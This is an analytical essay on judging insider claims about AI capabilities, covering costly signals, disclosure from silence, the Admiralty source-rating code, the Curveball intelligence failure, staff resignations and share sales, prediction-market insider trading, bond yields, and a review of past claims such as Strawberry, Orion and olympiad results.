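A claim is more believable when the speaker backs it with a costly signal, an act that would demand too much of the speaker to be worth doing if the claim were false. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea using the example of education. Employers cannot see ability directly, but if able workers find a degree easier to earn, a sufficiently demanding degree will be worth the effort only to them.

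Suppose being believed is worth $10 million to a company, and a certain act would cost it $6 million if its claim were true and $15 million if it were false. An honest company would gain $4 million by acting and a dishonest one would lose $5 million, so only the honest one would act. If the act cost $6 million and brought the same benefit in both cases, both companies would do it and outsiders would learn nothing, so even a very expensive act may not be good evidence.

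The published proof about unit distances is a strong signal by this standard. A company with a capable model could produce it in weeks, while a company without one would have had to solve the problem some other way. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in August is weaker evidence that Astra was dangerous. It would have been strange for OpenAI to stop while rivals kept training if it privately thought the model harmless. But outsiders don't know how much OpenAI lost by halting, and a reputation for caution has commercial value even if the model isn't dangerous.

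Outsiders learn little from an act that every company performs. Sobel calls this pooling, which means that speakers with different private information all send the same signal. Publishing a safety framework is an example in California, where the law requires every large developer to do it. Even when a signal separates honest speakers from dishonest ones, the honest ones usually have to give up more than they would if everyone already knew the truth. Resignations and bets can also be costly signals, if the person gives something up or puts money at risk.

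### When silence is informative

Sometimes a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it, perhaps because the listener can check what the speaker presents. Grossman and Milgrom independently showed in the early 1980s that, under certain conditions, the listener can then infer bad news from the speaker's silence.

Suppose a test gives every model a whole-number score from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and companies want to seem as capable as possible. If officials assume that a silent company has the average score, 5.5, every company with 6 or more will publish. The companies still silent have scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with 4 or 5 publish too. That lowers the average to 2, and companies with 3 publish. Those with 2 then do the same, and only a company with the lowest score has no reason to publish. Milgrom calls the listener's attitude "extreme skepticism",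 meaning the listener assumes that anyone who withholds a fact must be hiding the worst.

The argument depends on conditions that AI companies often do not meet. Officials must know that the company has a score. If half the companies had never run the test, a silent company might have nothing to report. In the example, officials would then estimate a silent company's score at about 4.6 on average, and companies with scores of 4 or less could safely stay quiet. Milgrom's result also assumes that the listener can tell when something is missing, but outsiders seldom can when they don't know which tests a company runs.

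Listeners can infer bad news from silence only if disclosure is also safe and permitted. Publishing the details of a new attack on encryption would help criminals, so Anthropic and OpenAI had a good reason not to name an algorithm in December, whether the weakness was serious or minor. Employees may be silent because of a non-disclosure agreement, and officials because the information is classified. The inference also fails if listeners disagree about which news is good, as they do about hacking ability. A high score may please investors and alarm regulators, so neither group can assume that a company that hides its score did badly.

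Silence is stronger evidence when it concerns a fact that the company certainly knows and could reveal without much harm. When OpenAI announced the unit distance proof, it did not disclose how many of Erdős's problems it had tried. That number would hardly have helped an attacker, so it is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI failed on many of them. The company may also have wanted to keep rivals from estimating how much computing it had used.

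Milgrom's paper contains a second version of the argument that fits private briefings well. The buyer has time to absorb only a few facts, and the seller presents the best ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that none of the omitted facts is better than the weakest one shown. Similarly, an official who sees three impressive demonstrations should expect the model's other results to be no better than the least impressive of the three.

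Many statements fall between claims that carry no penalty for lying and disclosures that can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines speakers who can lie but are penalized for it. An executive of a listed company may face lawsuits for misleading investors, while an anonymous employee who exaggerates mainly risks losing the reporter's trust. The employee may still deserve more belief if the executive has much more to gain from misleading people.

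### Rating the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have long had to act on reports they could not verify. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a rating system, now called the Admiralty code, which NATO still uses. It uses a letter to rate the source and a number to rate the information.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
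|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number on how well the report fits other information, especially whether independent sources confirm it. The two are graded separately, so an improbable rumour from a trusted informant is rated A5, and a known liar's report that others have confirmed is rated E1.

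For readers of AI news, the code's most useful ratings may be F, for a source whose reliability can't be judged, and 6, for a claim whose truth can't be judged. A reporter who has dealt with an engineer for years might rate that person B. Readers who see only "a person familiar with the matter" have no record to examine, so they should rate the source F. They can still place some trust in the reporter's judgment if the outlet has a good record with similar stories. If the claim is about a kind of ability that nobody has seen before, it may also rate a 6.

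Assessors are not very good at rating a source's reliability (a letter) separately from the information's credibility (a number). *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1968 study in which assessors mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. This may be partly because good sources do tend to supply good information, but later research suggests that assessors also use the letter as a clue to the number.

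People who receive the ratings also interpret them inconsistently. In 1975 the researcher Michael Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they saw differently rated reports about two camps and chose which camp an enemy was more likely to attack. In the other, they assigned a probability to each rating. In about a third of the comparisons, a captain's probabilities contradicted or failed to support the choice made in the first task, and the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least once.

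A natural explanation is that mixed ratings such as A5 are harder to interpret than matching ones such as A1. A 2023 study by Mandel and colleagues supported this, finding that analysts gave more similar answers on a second try when the letter and number agreed. Kelly and colleagues, who include Mandel, tested the idea again with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts. The analysts rated information with various codes from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness and how likely they were to use it, then answered the same questions again later in the session.

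This time the analysts' answers changed most for the matching codes and least for partly mismatched ones such as C1, a moderate difference of 0.65 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that the 2023 result came from its scoring method, which counted the same change as a bigger error when the answers were near the middle of the scale. But their own method mildly penalises answers near the ends, where ratings for matching codes tend to fall, so that method may have influenced the new result too. The studies show that the same person can read the same code differently on two occasions, but they do not establish which codes people read least consistently.

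The wording of the question also changed the answer. The analysts thought E1 information was somewhat more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but rated A5 as more trustworthy. A group of 175 non-experts also found A5 more trustworthy, but did not clearly rate either as more accurate. An editor may therefore get different answers from the same colleague by asking "do we trust this?" instead of "is this true?" These experiments used ratings without real reports attached, so analysts may judge differently when they have the full text and time to think.

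### Curveball

The Iraqi informant known as "Curveball" shows how much damage one source can do when officials count his claims several times. Curveball, a chemical engineer, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. That service would not let American officers question him, but it passed its notes to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch that handled them saw its job as passing reports along and did not check whether he was reliable.

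In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources, but there were only three besides Curveball, and each had provided a single report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report. Another retracted his story a year later.

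With the likelihood ratio of 4 from the earlier example, four independent sources would multiply the odds by 256. Without the known fabricator, the remaining three would multiply them by 64, and Curveball alone would multiply them by only 4. His hundred reports add detail to his story but still count as one source. Other countries' services had also judged the core of his account reliable in 2001, but at least one of them was receiving his reports too, so its opinion was not fully independent of him.

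Much of the apparent confirmation was about as likely if the source was lying as if he was telling the truth. American contractors found that his design for a mobile factory would work, but a trained engineer could have invented a workable design. Satellite images confirmed some of the buildings he described, which suggested only that he had been there. Satellite images also showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used at one site. This was evidence against him, but analysts dismissed it by speculating that Iraq had built a temporary wall to deceive them. Once they treated missing evidence as proof of good hiding, almost nothing could have lowered their confidence.

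The agencies also confused the two ratings in the Admiralty code. They described Curveball as "credible", apparently meaning that his information was technically plausible. Policymakers could easily read this as a judgement that he was honest. The agencies had no good basis for that judgement because they had never interviewed him.

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the United Nations on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Both major US investigations concluded that this claim rested mainly on information obtained indirectly from Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005) reports that he also influenced assessments on subjects where he had claimed no inside knowledge. The CIA finally questioned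 him in March 2004, concluded that he had made up his story, and withdrew his reports. He had claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the factories in 1998, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time.

Some CIA officers doubted Curveball before Powell's speech, but one of them did not press the point at first because he assumed the agencies had other sources. Reporters and readers can make the same mistake when ten outlets repeat a story that they all took from a single outlet.

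### Where the method is weak

The calculations are exact, but the numbers that go into them are not. People can reasonably disagree about the prior, the probability they assign before hearing the evidence. A sceptic might start a breakthrough claim at 1% and someone who expects rapid progress might start it at 20%. With the same sources as before, they end up far apart:

| Prior | One source | Three independent sources | Three sources, even chance of common origin |
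|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 39% | 6% |
| 5% | 17% | 77% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% | 94% | 61% |

The usual way to weigh an insider's claim is to check how often similar claims have come true, but someone has to decide which claims are similar. After the mathematical results of 2026, a claim that AI has found another hard proof deserves a higher starting probability than a claim that it has suddenly become much better at office work, though how much higher is a matter of judgement.

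The likelihoods are guesses too. If a source would back a false claim with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, the likelihood ratio for each source falls from 4 to 2, and three independent sources raise the claim's probability from 5% to only 30%, instead of 77%. Nobody has measured this probability for employees of AI companies, and it surely differs between employees. The chance that the sources share a common origin is at least as hard to estimate, because protecting a source often means hiding the details that would reveal that origin.

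Cheap talk models assume that the listener knows the speaker's bias, but outsiders may not even know whether an AI company is inclined to overstate or understate its system's capabilities. The company may want investors to see the system as powerful, regulators to see it as safe, and rivals to know nothing about it.

Readers who are unsure which numbers to use can try a range of them. If every plausible set puts the claim's probability below 30%, they can treat the claim as unlikely without choosing one figure. If the results run from 6% to 94%, the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, and the inputs that change the result most are the ones to investigate. Two people who disagree can also find out whether they differ about the prior or about the sources, since resolving each kind of disagreement takes different evidence.

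A reader who writes down each estimate before the outcome is known can later check the method. About a quarter of the claims given a 25% chance should turn out to be true. One outcome reveals very little, because 25% may have been a good estimate even for a claim that comes true. A reader would need dozens of checkable claims to tell good judgement from luck.

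## What staff conduct and market bets reveal

People inside an AI company can reveal what they believe through what they do with their jobs and savings, even if they tell no one. Some of these acts are costly signals, but nearly all also have ordinary explanations.

### Resignations, equity and share sales

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". He blamed a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and planned to study poetry. The letter didn't describe any model or test result. A confidentiality agreement may have kept him from being specific, but the letter is weak evidence about AI capabilities because it is vague enough to fit many explanations.

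The timing of a resignation is weak evidence too. A company with 5,000 employees and 10% annual turnover loses about ten people a week, so some departures will fall close to any secret test by chance. Several resignations from one team are harder to explain by chance. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, left in the same week. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. He was well placed to know OpenAI's priorities, but his complaint did not show that the company had a dangerous model.

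Giving up equity is a stronger signal. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is good evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise the company, but he could still be wrong about how fast AI will advance.

Outsiders also need to know what a departing employee gets in return. In June 2025 Altman said Meta was offering some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his description. A researcher who gave up unvested OpenAI shares for an offer anywhere near that size lost nothing overall, so outsiders can learn little about OpenAI's models from the move.

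Share sales are also ambiguous evidence of what staff expect from AI. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, so they sold less than two-thirds of the maximum. They may have held back because they expected the price to rise. But those who sold may have wanted a house or a less risky portfolio, since employees of a private company get few chances to sell. Someone who expects AI to transform the world could reasonably keep their shares because they will be worth far more, or sell them because money may matter less afterwards.

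Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make some share sales easier to follow. US rules require directors and senior officers of listed companies to report their trades within two business days. Most researchers do not have to report theirs. Executives also often schedule sales months in advance, so the dates of those sales are uninformative.

### Hiring, computing and security

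Companies also act on inside knowledge, sometimes visibly. On 27 December 2025 Altman advertised for a head of preparedness, the person in charge of assessing OpenAI's models for severe risks, at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. He wrote that models were starting to find critical security flaws. The vacancy and salary are weak evidence that OpenAI had seen something frightening, because previous holders of the job had moved to other work and AI companies pay many senior staff as much. Altman's remark about security flaws was more informative, because he named a field that outsiders could watch.

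Computing contracts involve much larger sums. On 3 November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years, or about $5.4 billion a year. Executives who privately thought their next models would disappoint would have had less reason to sign. But OpenAI also needed computers to serve its existing customers, and its user growth was public knowledge. Rivals were signing similar contracts, so the deal was weak evidence of a secret advance; a company trying to keep up might have signed it too.

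Sudden security measures can follow a discovery about a model, as when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, but they can also follow a theft or the fear of one. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms and limited which staff could know about sensitive projects. It linked the changes to worries about foreign spying and to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which OpenAI suspected of copying its models through distillation. An employee who noticed the fingerprint checks could easily have guessed that OpenAI had made a breakthrough, even though a competitor's product was enough to explain them.

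### Hints on social media

A hint usually carries little risk for its author, who can deny having meant anything by it. On 4 January 2025 Altman published a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI progress becomes too fast to predict. He then explained that the line could refer to the idea that we live in a simulation, or to the difficulty of knowing when the critical moment comes, so no later event could have shown the post to be wrong.

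On 20 January he wrote that hype was out of control, that OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence, and that followers should cut their expectations "100x". This second post deserves more weight because it was definite and went against OpenAI's commercial interest in seeming far ahead.

### How a prediction market works

A prediction market lets people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. Typically, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event occurs by a set date and nothing otherwise. Contracts about AI products are now common on the two largest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, according to The Information.

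Suppose a "yes" share that pays $1 if a model is released by 30 June costs 30 cents. A trader who puts the probability at 50% expects to make 20 cents a share and should buy, while one who puts it at 10% should sell. The price settles where their orders balance, so people read 30 cents as a probability of about 30%. This is approximate because traders pay fees, tie up their money until the contract settles, and may not have enough to bet as much as their beliefs justify.

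An employee who knows that the launch is set for 25 June expects to make nearly 70 cents on each 30-cent share. Buying uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price, so the price begins to reflect what the employee knows even if the employee never tells anyone.

A false rumour has the same effect. If traders are offering 1,000 shares at each price from 31 to 60 cents, anyone can push the price from 30 to 60 cents by buying all 30,000 shares for $13,650. If the true probability is still 30%, those shares are worth $9,000 on average, so the buyer should expect to lose $4,650. Someone who wants investors to think a launch is near might accept that loss. With a hundred times as many shares on offer, the same move would cost $1.4 million. Other traders may also see the jump, assume that an insider caused it, and buy too. The price then seems to reflect many separate opinions, even though the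 later buyers were only reacting to the first purchase.

Even an accurate price on a release-date contract may reveal little about a model's capabilities, because a company can launch a disappointing model on schedule. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that the price on Polymarket's contract for the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. Insiders may have been buying, but traders without inside information may also have been reacting to a screenshot, apparently taken from GPT-5, that Altman posted publicly that weekend.

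### Bets on confidential information

In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Company policy forbids staff from using such information for personal gain and explicitly covers these markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relays a report by Wired, does not name the employee or give the size of the bets.

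The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the most striking case, 13 accounts with no earlier activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser, all within 40 hours of its unveiling. One would expect insiders to use new accounts and place large bets just before an announcement. But one person can open 13 accounts, and outsiders acting on a rumour could trade in the same way, so the figures do not establish how many employees traded, if any did.

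The first prosecution of an AI company's employee over such bets concerned Google's annual list of the most searched people and topics, not an AI model. On 27 May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer living in Switzerland. They allege that he risked $2,754,092 on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Google put him on leave and said he had used a tool open to all employees, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. In July his lawyers told the judge which defences they were considering, Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports.

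Fortune (2026) reports that one of his alleged bets was that the singer d4vd would top the list, when the market put the chance near zero. Anyone relying on that price would have been badly misled, even though at least one trader allegedly knew the answer. Inside knowledge improves a price only if the insider buys enough to move it or other traders notice.

Prosecutors brought charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Wire fraud requires the theft of property, which became harder to prove in July 2025, when a court overturned the conviction of a former manager at OpenSea, a market for digital collectibles. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, confidential information counts as property only if it has economic value to the business. The complaint against Spagnuolo therefore describes at length the search list's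 value to Google.

Commodities fraud does not require property, but the contracts must count as "swaps", a kind of financial contract that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates. The law firm Sidley thinks this may be harder to establish for contracts on search rankings than for those in an earlier case, which concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, because the capture could affect oil prices. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports that the earlier case, against a US soldier who pleaded not guilty, was the first of two that New York prosecutors brought in 2026. A contract on a major AI release might qualify more easily, since a new model can move the share prices of several large companies. It is also unclear how far the law applies to an Italian citizen trading from Switzerland.

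The platforms once welcomed insiders. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios in 2025 that his market "creates this financial incentive to divulge information". Insiders make prices more accurate, but they profit at the expense of other traders, who may leave if they keep losing. An employee with a large bet might also be tempted to delay a launch. Kalshi bans insider trading, and by June 2026 one leading platform planned to make some users verify their employer before trading in sensitive markets. If such rules work, prices will reflect less inside information from AI companies.

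### The interest rate argument

Bond prices depend on what investors expect over decades. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI soon. They define transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

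People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In a simple model the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *m*

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *m* is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If growth were 30%, it would be 31%.

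Investors probably aren't certain of either outcome, so the effect of a modest probability matters more. The table applies the same assumptions to a 30-year bond. In the boom, growth jumps from 2% to 30% after 20 years.

| Probability of the scenario | 30-year real rate, boom | 30-year real rate, extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
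| 50% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 12.3% | No rate would attract lenders |

The two columns are close because a dollar paid in 30 years is worth almost nothing to someone who by then is either extremely rich or dead. A 10% chance of either outcome therefore lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which raises its yearly return by only about a third of a percentage point. Low rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation, but investors could still see a one-in-ten chance of it.

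In an early version of the argument, published on a forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave two possible explanations for low rates: either transformative AI is probably decades away, or markets are badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued for the first explanation, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023. By 31 March 2026 the rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, Halperin noted in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He still considered it within historical norms and attributed the rise since the pandemic mostly to monetary policy. If AI explained the whole increase since 2023, the increase would correspond to a chance of nearly 30% in the model above. But nobody can separate AI's share from the rest, and the 2023 and 2026 figures may come from different measures. AI companies'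 heavy borrowing for data centres probably also pushes rates up.

Most bond traders have never seen an unreleased model, so interest rates are a guide to what investors believe based on public information. A reader can use them to choose a prior for an insider's claim, but not to confirm or refute it.

### The main objections

Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. But this evidence comes from ordinary growth, and an AI boom might be different. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI brings new treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford them.

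The gains from AI may also go to a few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Households that expect AI to take their income, and own little of the capital that replaces them, have good reason to save in safe bonds. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates instead rose, settling at about 35% once AI brought 30% growth. Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates depends on who owns it, which can't be inferred from bond prices alone.

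People also may not respond to danger as the argument assumes. Someone who fears a catastrophe but thinks they could survive it might save to prepare, which would lower interest rates.

Share prices are also hard to interpret. Fast growth could raise company profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) uses a model that AI agents largely wrote to argue that people may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI, so a high share price need not mean that investors think a transformation is likely.

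### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; updated July 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If each release made transformative AI seem closer, yields should have risen under the interest rate argument. Instead, they fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

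To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes around them. For ten-year bonds, fewer than 1% of the random sets gave results as extreme over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that the overall result was still significant at the 5% level with this window (*p* = 0.039), but not with 30 days on each side (*p* = 0.132).

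They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a site where people forecast events. For 17 releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier, and for 13 it moved later. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. In the standard model, this would mean good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including gains that go mainly to wealthy savers and a belief that AI will improve the government's finances.

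Björkegren's results make the pattern harder to interpret. He studied 47 models, 23 of them open, meaning that anyone could download them. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. Because open and closed models use similar technology, investors may have been responding to who would profit from it. Alternatively, the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

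The falls that Andrews and Farboodi found began 10 to 15 trading days before release, which suggests that information may have leaked, since outside testers had some of the models early. METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public. But the market for US government debt is worth tens of trillions of dollars, and a few testers trading on what they had seen could hardly move it. Leaks could explain the early falls only if the information reached large investors, and no one has documented that it did.

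## Insider claims compared with what happened

Resignations, share sales and bond yields are indirect evidence of what insiders know. Comparing insiders' earlier claims with what followed is a more direct way to judge how far to trust them. For each claim, the comparison below lists who claimed exactly what, and when, whether outsiders could check it, what happened next and how long that took. A claim is borne out if events matched it roughly as worded, and partly borne out if only a separable part of it came true. It is undecidable if the wording is too loose to be proved wrong, the evidence is still private or the date it refers to has not arrived.

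These cases are here because they became famous. Modest claims that came true without attracting attention are missing, and so are rumours that no reporter thought worth printing. The share of these claims that came true therefore does not show how often insiders are right.

### Strawberry

On 27 August 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had demonstrated Strawberry, a project formerly called Q*, to American national security officials that summer. The article described Strawberry as a technical breakthrough that could help models with complex tasks such as math problems. Its source for the meetings was one person with direct knowledge of them. Readers could not check whether the meetings had happened or whether Strawberry had the ability described.

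Sixteen days later OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of the model that The Information identified as Strawberry. Unlike earlier models, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the AIME, a 15-question exam that helps select the US mathematics olympiad team, OpenAI reported that the full o1 model averaged 74% and GPT-4o averaged 12%. The preview scored about 45%, and customers had to wait until December for the full version.

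The claim about the technology proved correct. The account of the meetings still depends on one person. OpenAI said at launch that the American and British AI safety institutes had received early access to a research version. This makes the meetings more plausible but doesn't confirm them, because those institutes are not the national security officials in the report.

### Orion and the slowdown of 2024

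On 9 November 2024 The Information reported on Orion, OpenAI's next large model. According to TechCrunch's summary, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who had tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, and perhaps not reliably better at coding. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds that, according to anonymous staff, Orion had matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, which makes the final result look more disappointing. A week later, *Trouble ahead?* (2024), an agency story carried by TechCentral, described similar difficulties elsewhere in the industry.

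Outsiders could not test Orion, but many drew a far broader conclusion than the employees had. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opens by suggesting that language models had "hit a ceiling". Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, thought the era of explosive growth in AI might be ending. Others objected at once. Marketing AI Institute quotes an OpenAI employee who pointed out on 10 November that models like o1 could also improve by using more computing on each answer. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Laws* (2024) dismissed the pessimism as "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* probably gave the best judgement at the time, describing the reports as technically accurate but easy to misread.

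OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, 110 days after the first report. The employees had described it well. In OpenAI's launch results, the model solved 38.0% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4o and 61.0% for o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost far less to run. In April, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

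But AI progress as a whole did not slow down. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, although an index built on one restrictive coding test showed no change. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that has continued since, estimates that the rate of improvement on Epoch AI's composite index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. On this reading, the acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. OpenAI would therefore have been pulling ahead by another method while its staff were disappointed with its largest model.

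### The "super-agents" of January 2025

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported on 19 January that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would within weeks announce a breakthrough that "unleashes Ph.D.-level super-agents to do complex human tasks". Its sources in the US government and at AI companies called the advance significant, and several OpenAI staff had told friends they were "both jazzed and spooked". Axios named no product, and no test for what would count as a super-agent. Its most specific detail was that Altman would brief officials on 30 January, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO to brief US officials on advanced AI agents* (2025) notes that a newsletter had reportedly told its readers about the meeting a week earlier.

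Axios itself warned that investors have reason to exaggerate small advances and that agents would fail commercially if they kept making things up. It also quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had just complained about "vague AI hype". Fortune (2025) still called the article "rather breathless". In his 20 January post calling for lower expectations, Altman also wrote that OpenAI would not deploy artificial general intelligence the next month.

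OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, four days after the Axios report. Operator completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use on which people score about 72%. *The AI Deep State?* (Kyrylenko, 2025) relays a later Axios report that the 30 January briefing included a demonstration of agent technology due for release that quarter. On 2 February OpenAI launched "deep research", which searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with references. An unnamed "AI insider" in the original Axios report had praised "the ability to do deep research", so at least one source probably knew about the product before its launch.

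Agents arrived within weeks, as the sources predicted, but they could do less than the sources claimed. One of Axios' examples was an agent that could design, test and deliver new payment software on request. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best public model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Building payment software takes much longer. Altman's correction was right about the following month.

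Loose wording also made it possible to report the claim as confirmed when it had not been. Tech.co's *Rumors Were Right* treated ChatGPT Gov as the promised super-agent, but ChatGPT Gov was a version of the ordinary chatbot that government agencies could run on their own cloud systems. OpenAI had announced it two days before the briefing.

### Olympiad gold and the Erdős mistake

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold that year. OpenAI had asked three former medallists to mark the answers instead of going through the organisers, but it published the proofs so that anyone competent could check them. Two days later Google DeepMind announced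 that a version of Gemini had achieved the same score, and that the olympiad's own coordinators had marked its answers.

The proofs held up, which confirmed the claim. Nobody could tell from the proofs how much computing the models had used or how many attempts had gone into each answer. But the insiders clearly had something that customers lacked. When the testing project MathArena gave the same problems to public models, the best earned about 31% of the marks, too few for a bronze medal. OpenAI expected to wait many months before releasing a model this strong at mathematics. In late November, 131 days after Wei's announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a downloadable model that it reported had also reached gold standard on the 2025 problems.

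That autumn OpenAI made a much worse claim about mathematics. On 17 October Kevin Weil, its vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website cataloguing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post, and the episode was over in about a day.

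GPT-5, the website and the papers were all public, so secrecy didn't cause this mistake, and Weil could have avoided it by asking Bloom first. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it isn't what Weil had claimed. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture seven months later doesn't make the claim true, since Weil was writing about ten particular problems and a different model.

### Proofs from unreleased models

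By 2026 companies were publishing enough mathematics from unreleased models for outsiders to judge those models without using them. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one such model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. This is 0.4% of the total, but more errors may be found, because some of the papers are harder to check than others. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. People have to check the other 400 or so themselves.

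This time the number of attempts also became known. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Someone who saw only the 722 manuscripts could easily think the model solved every problem it tried.

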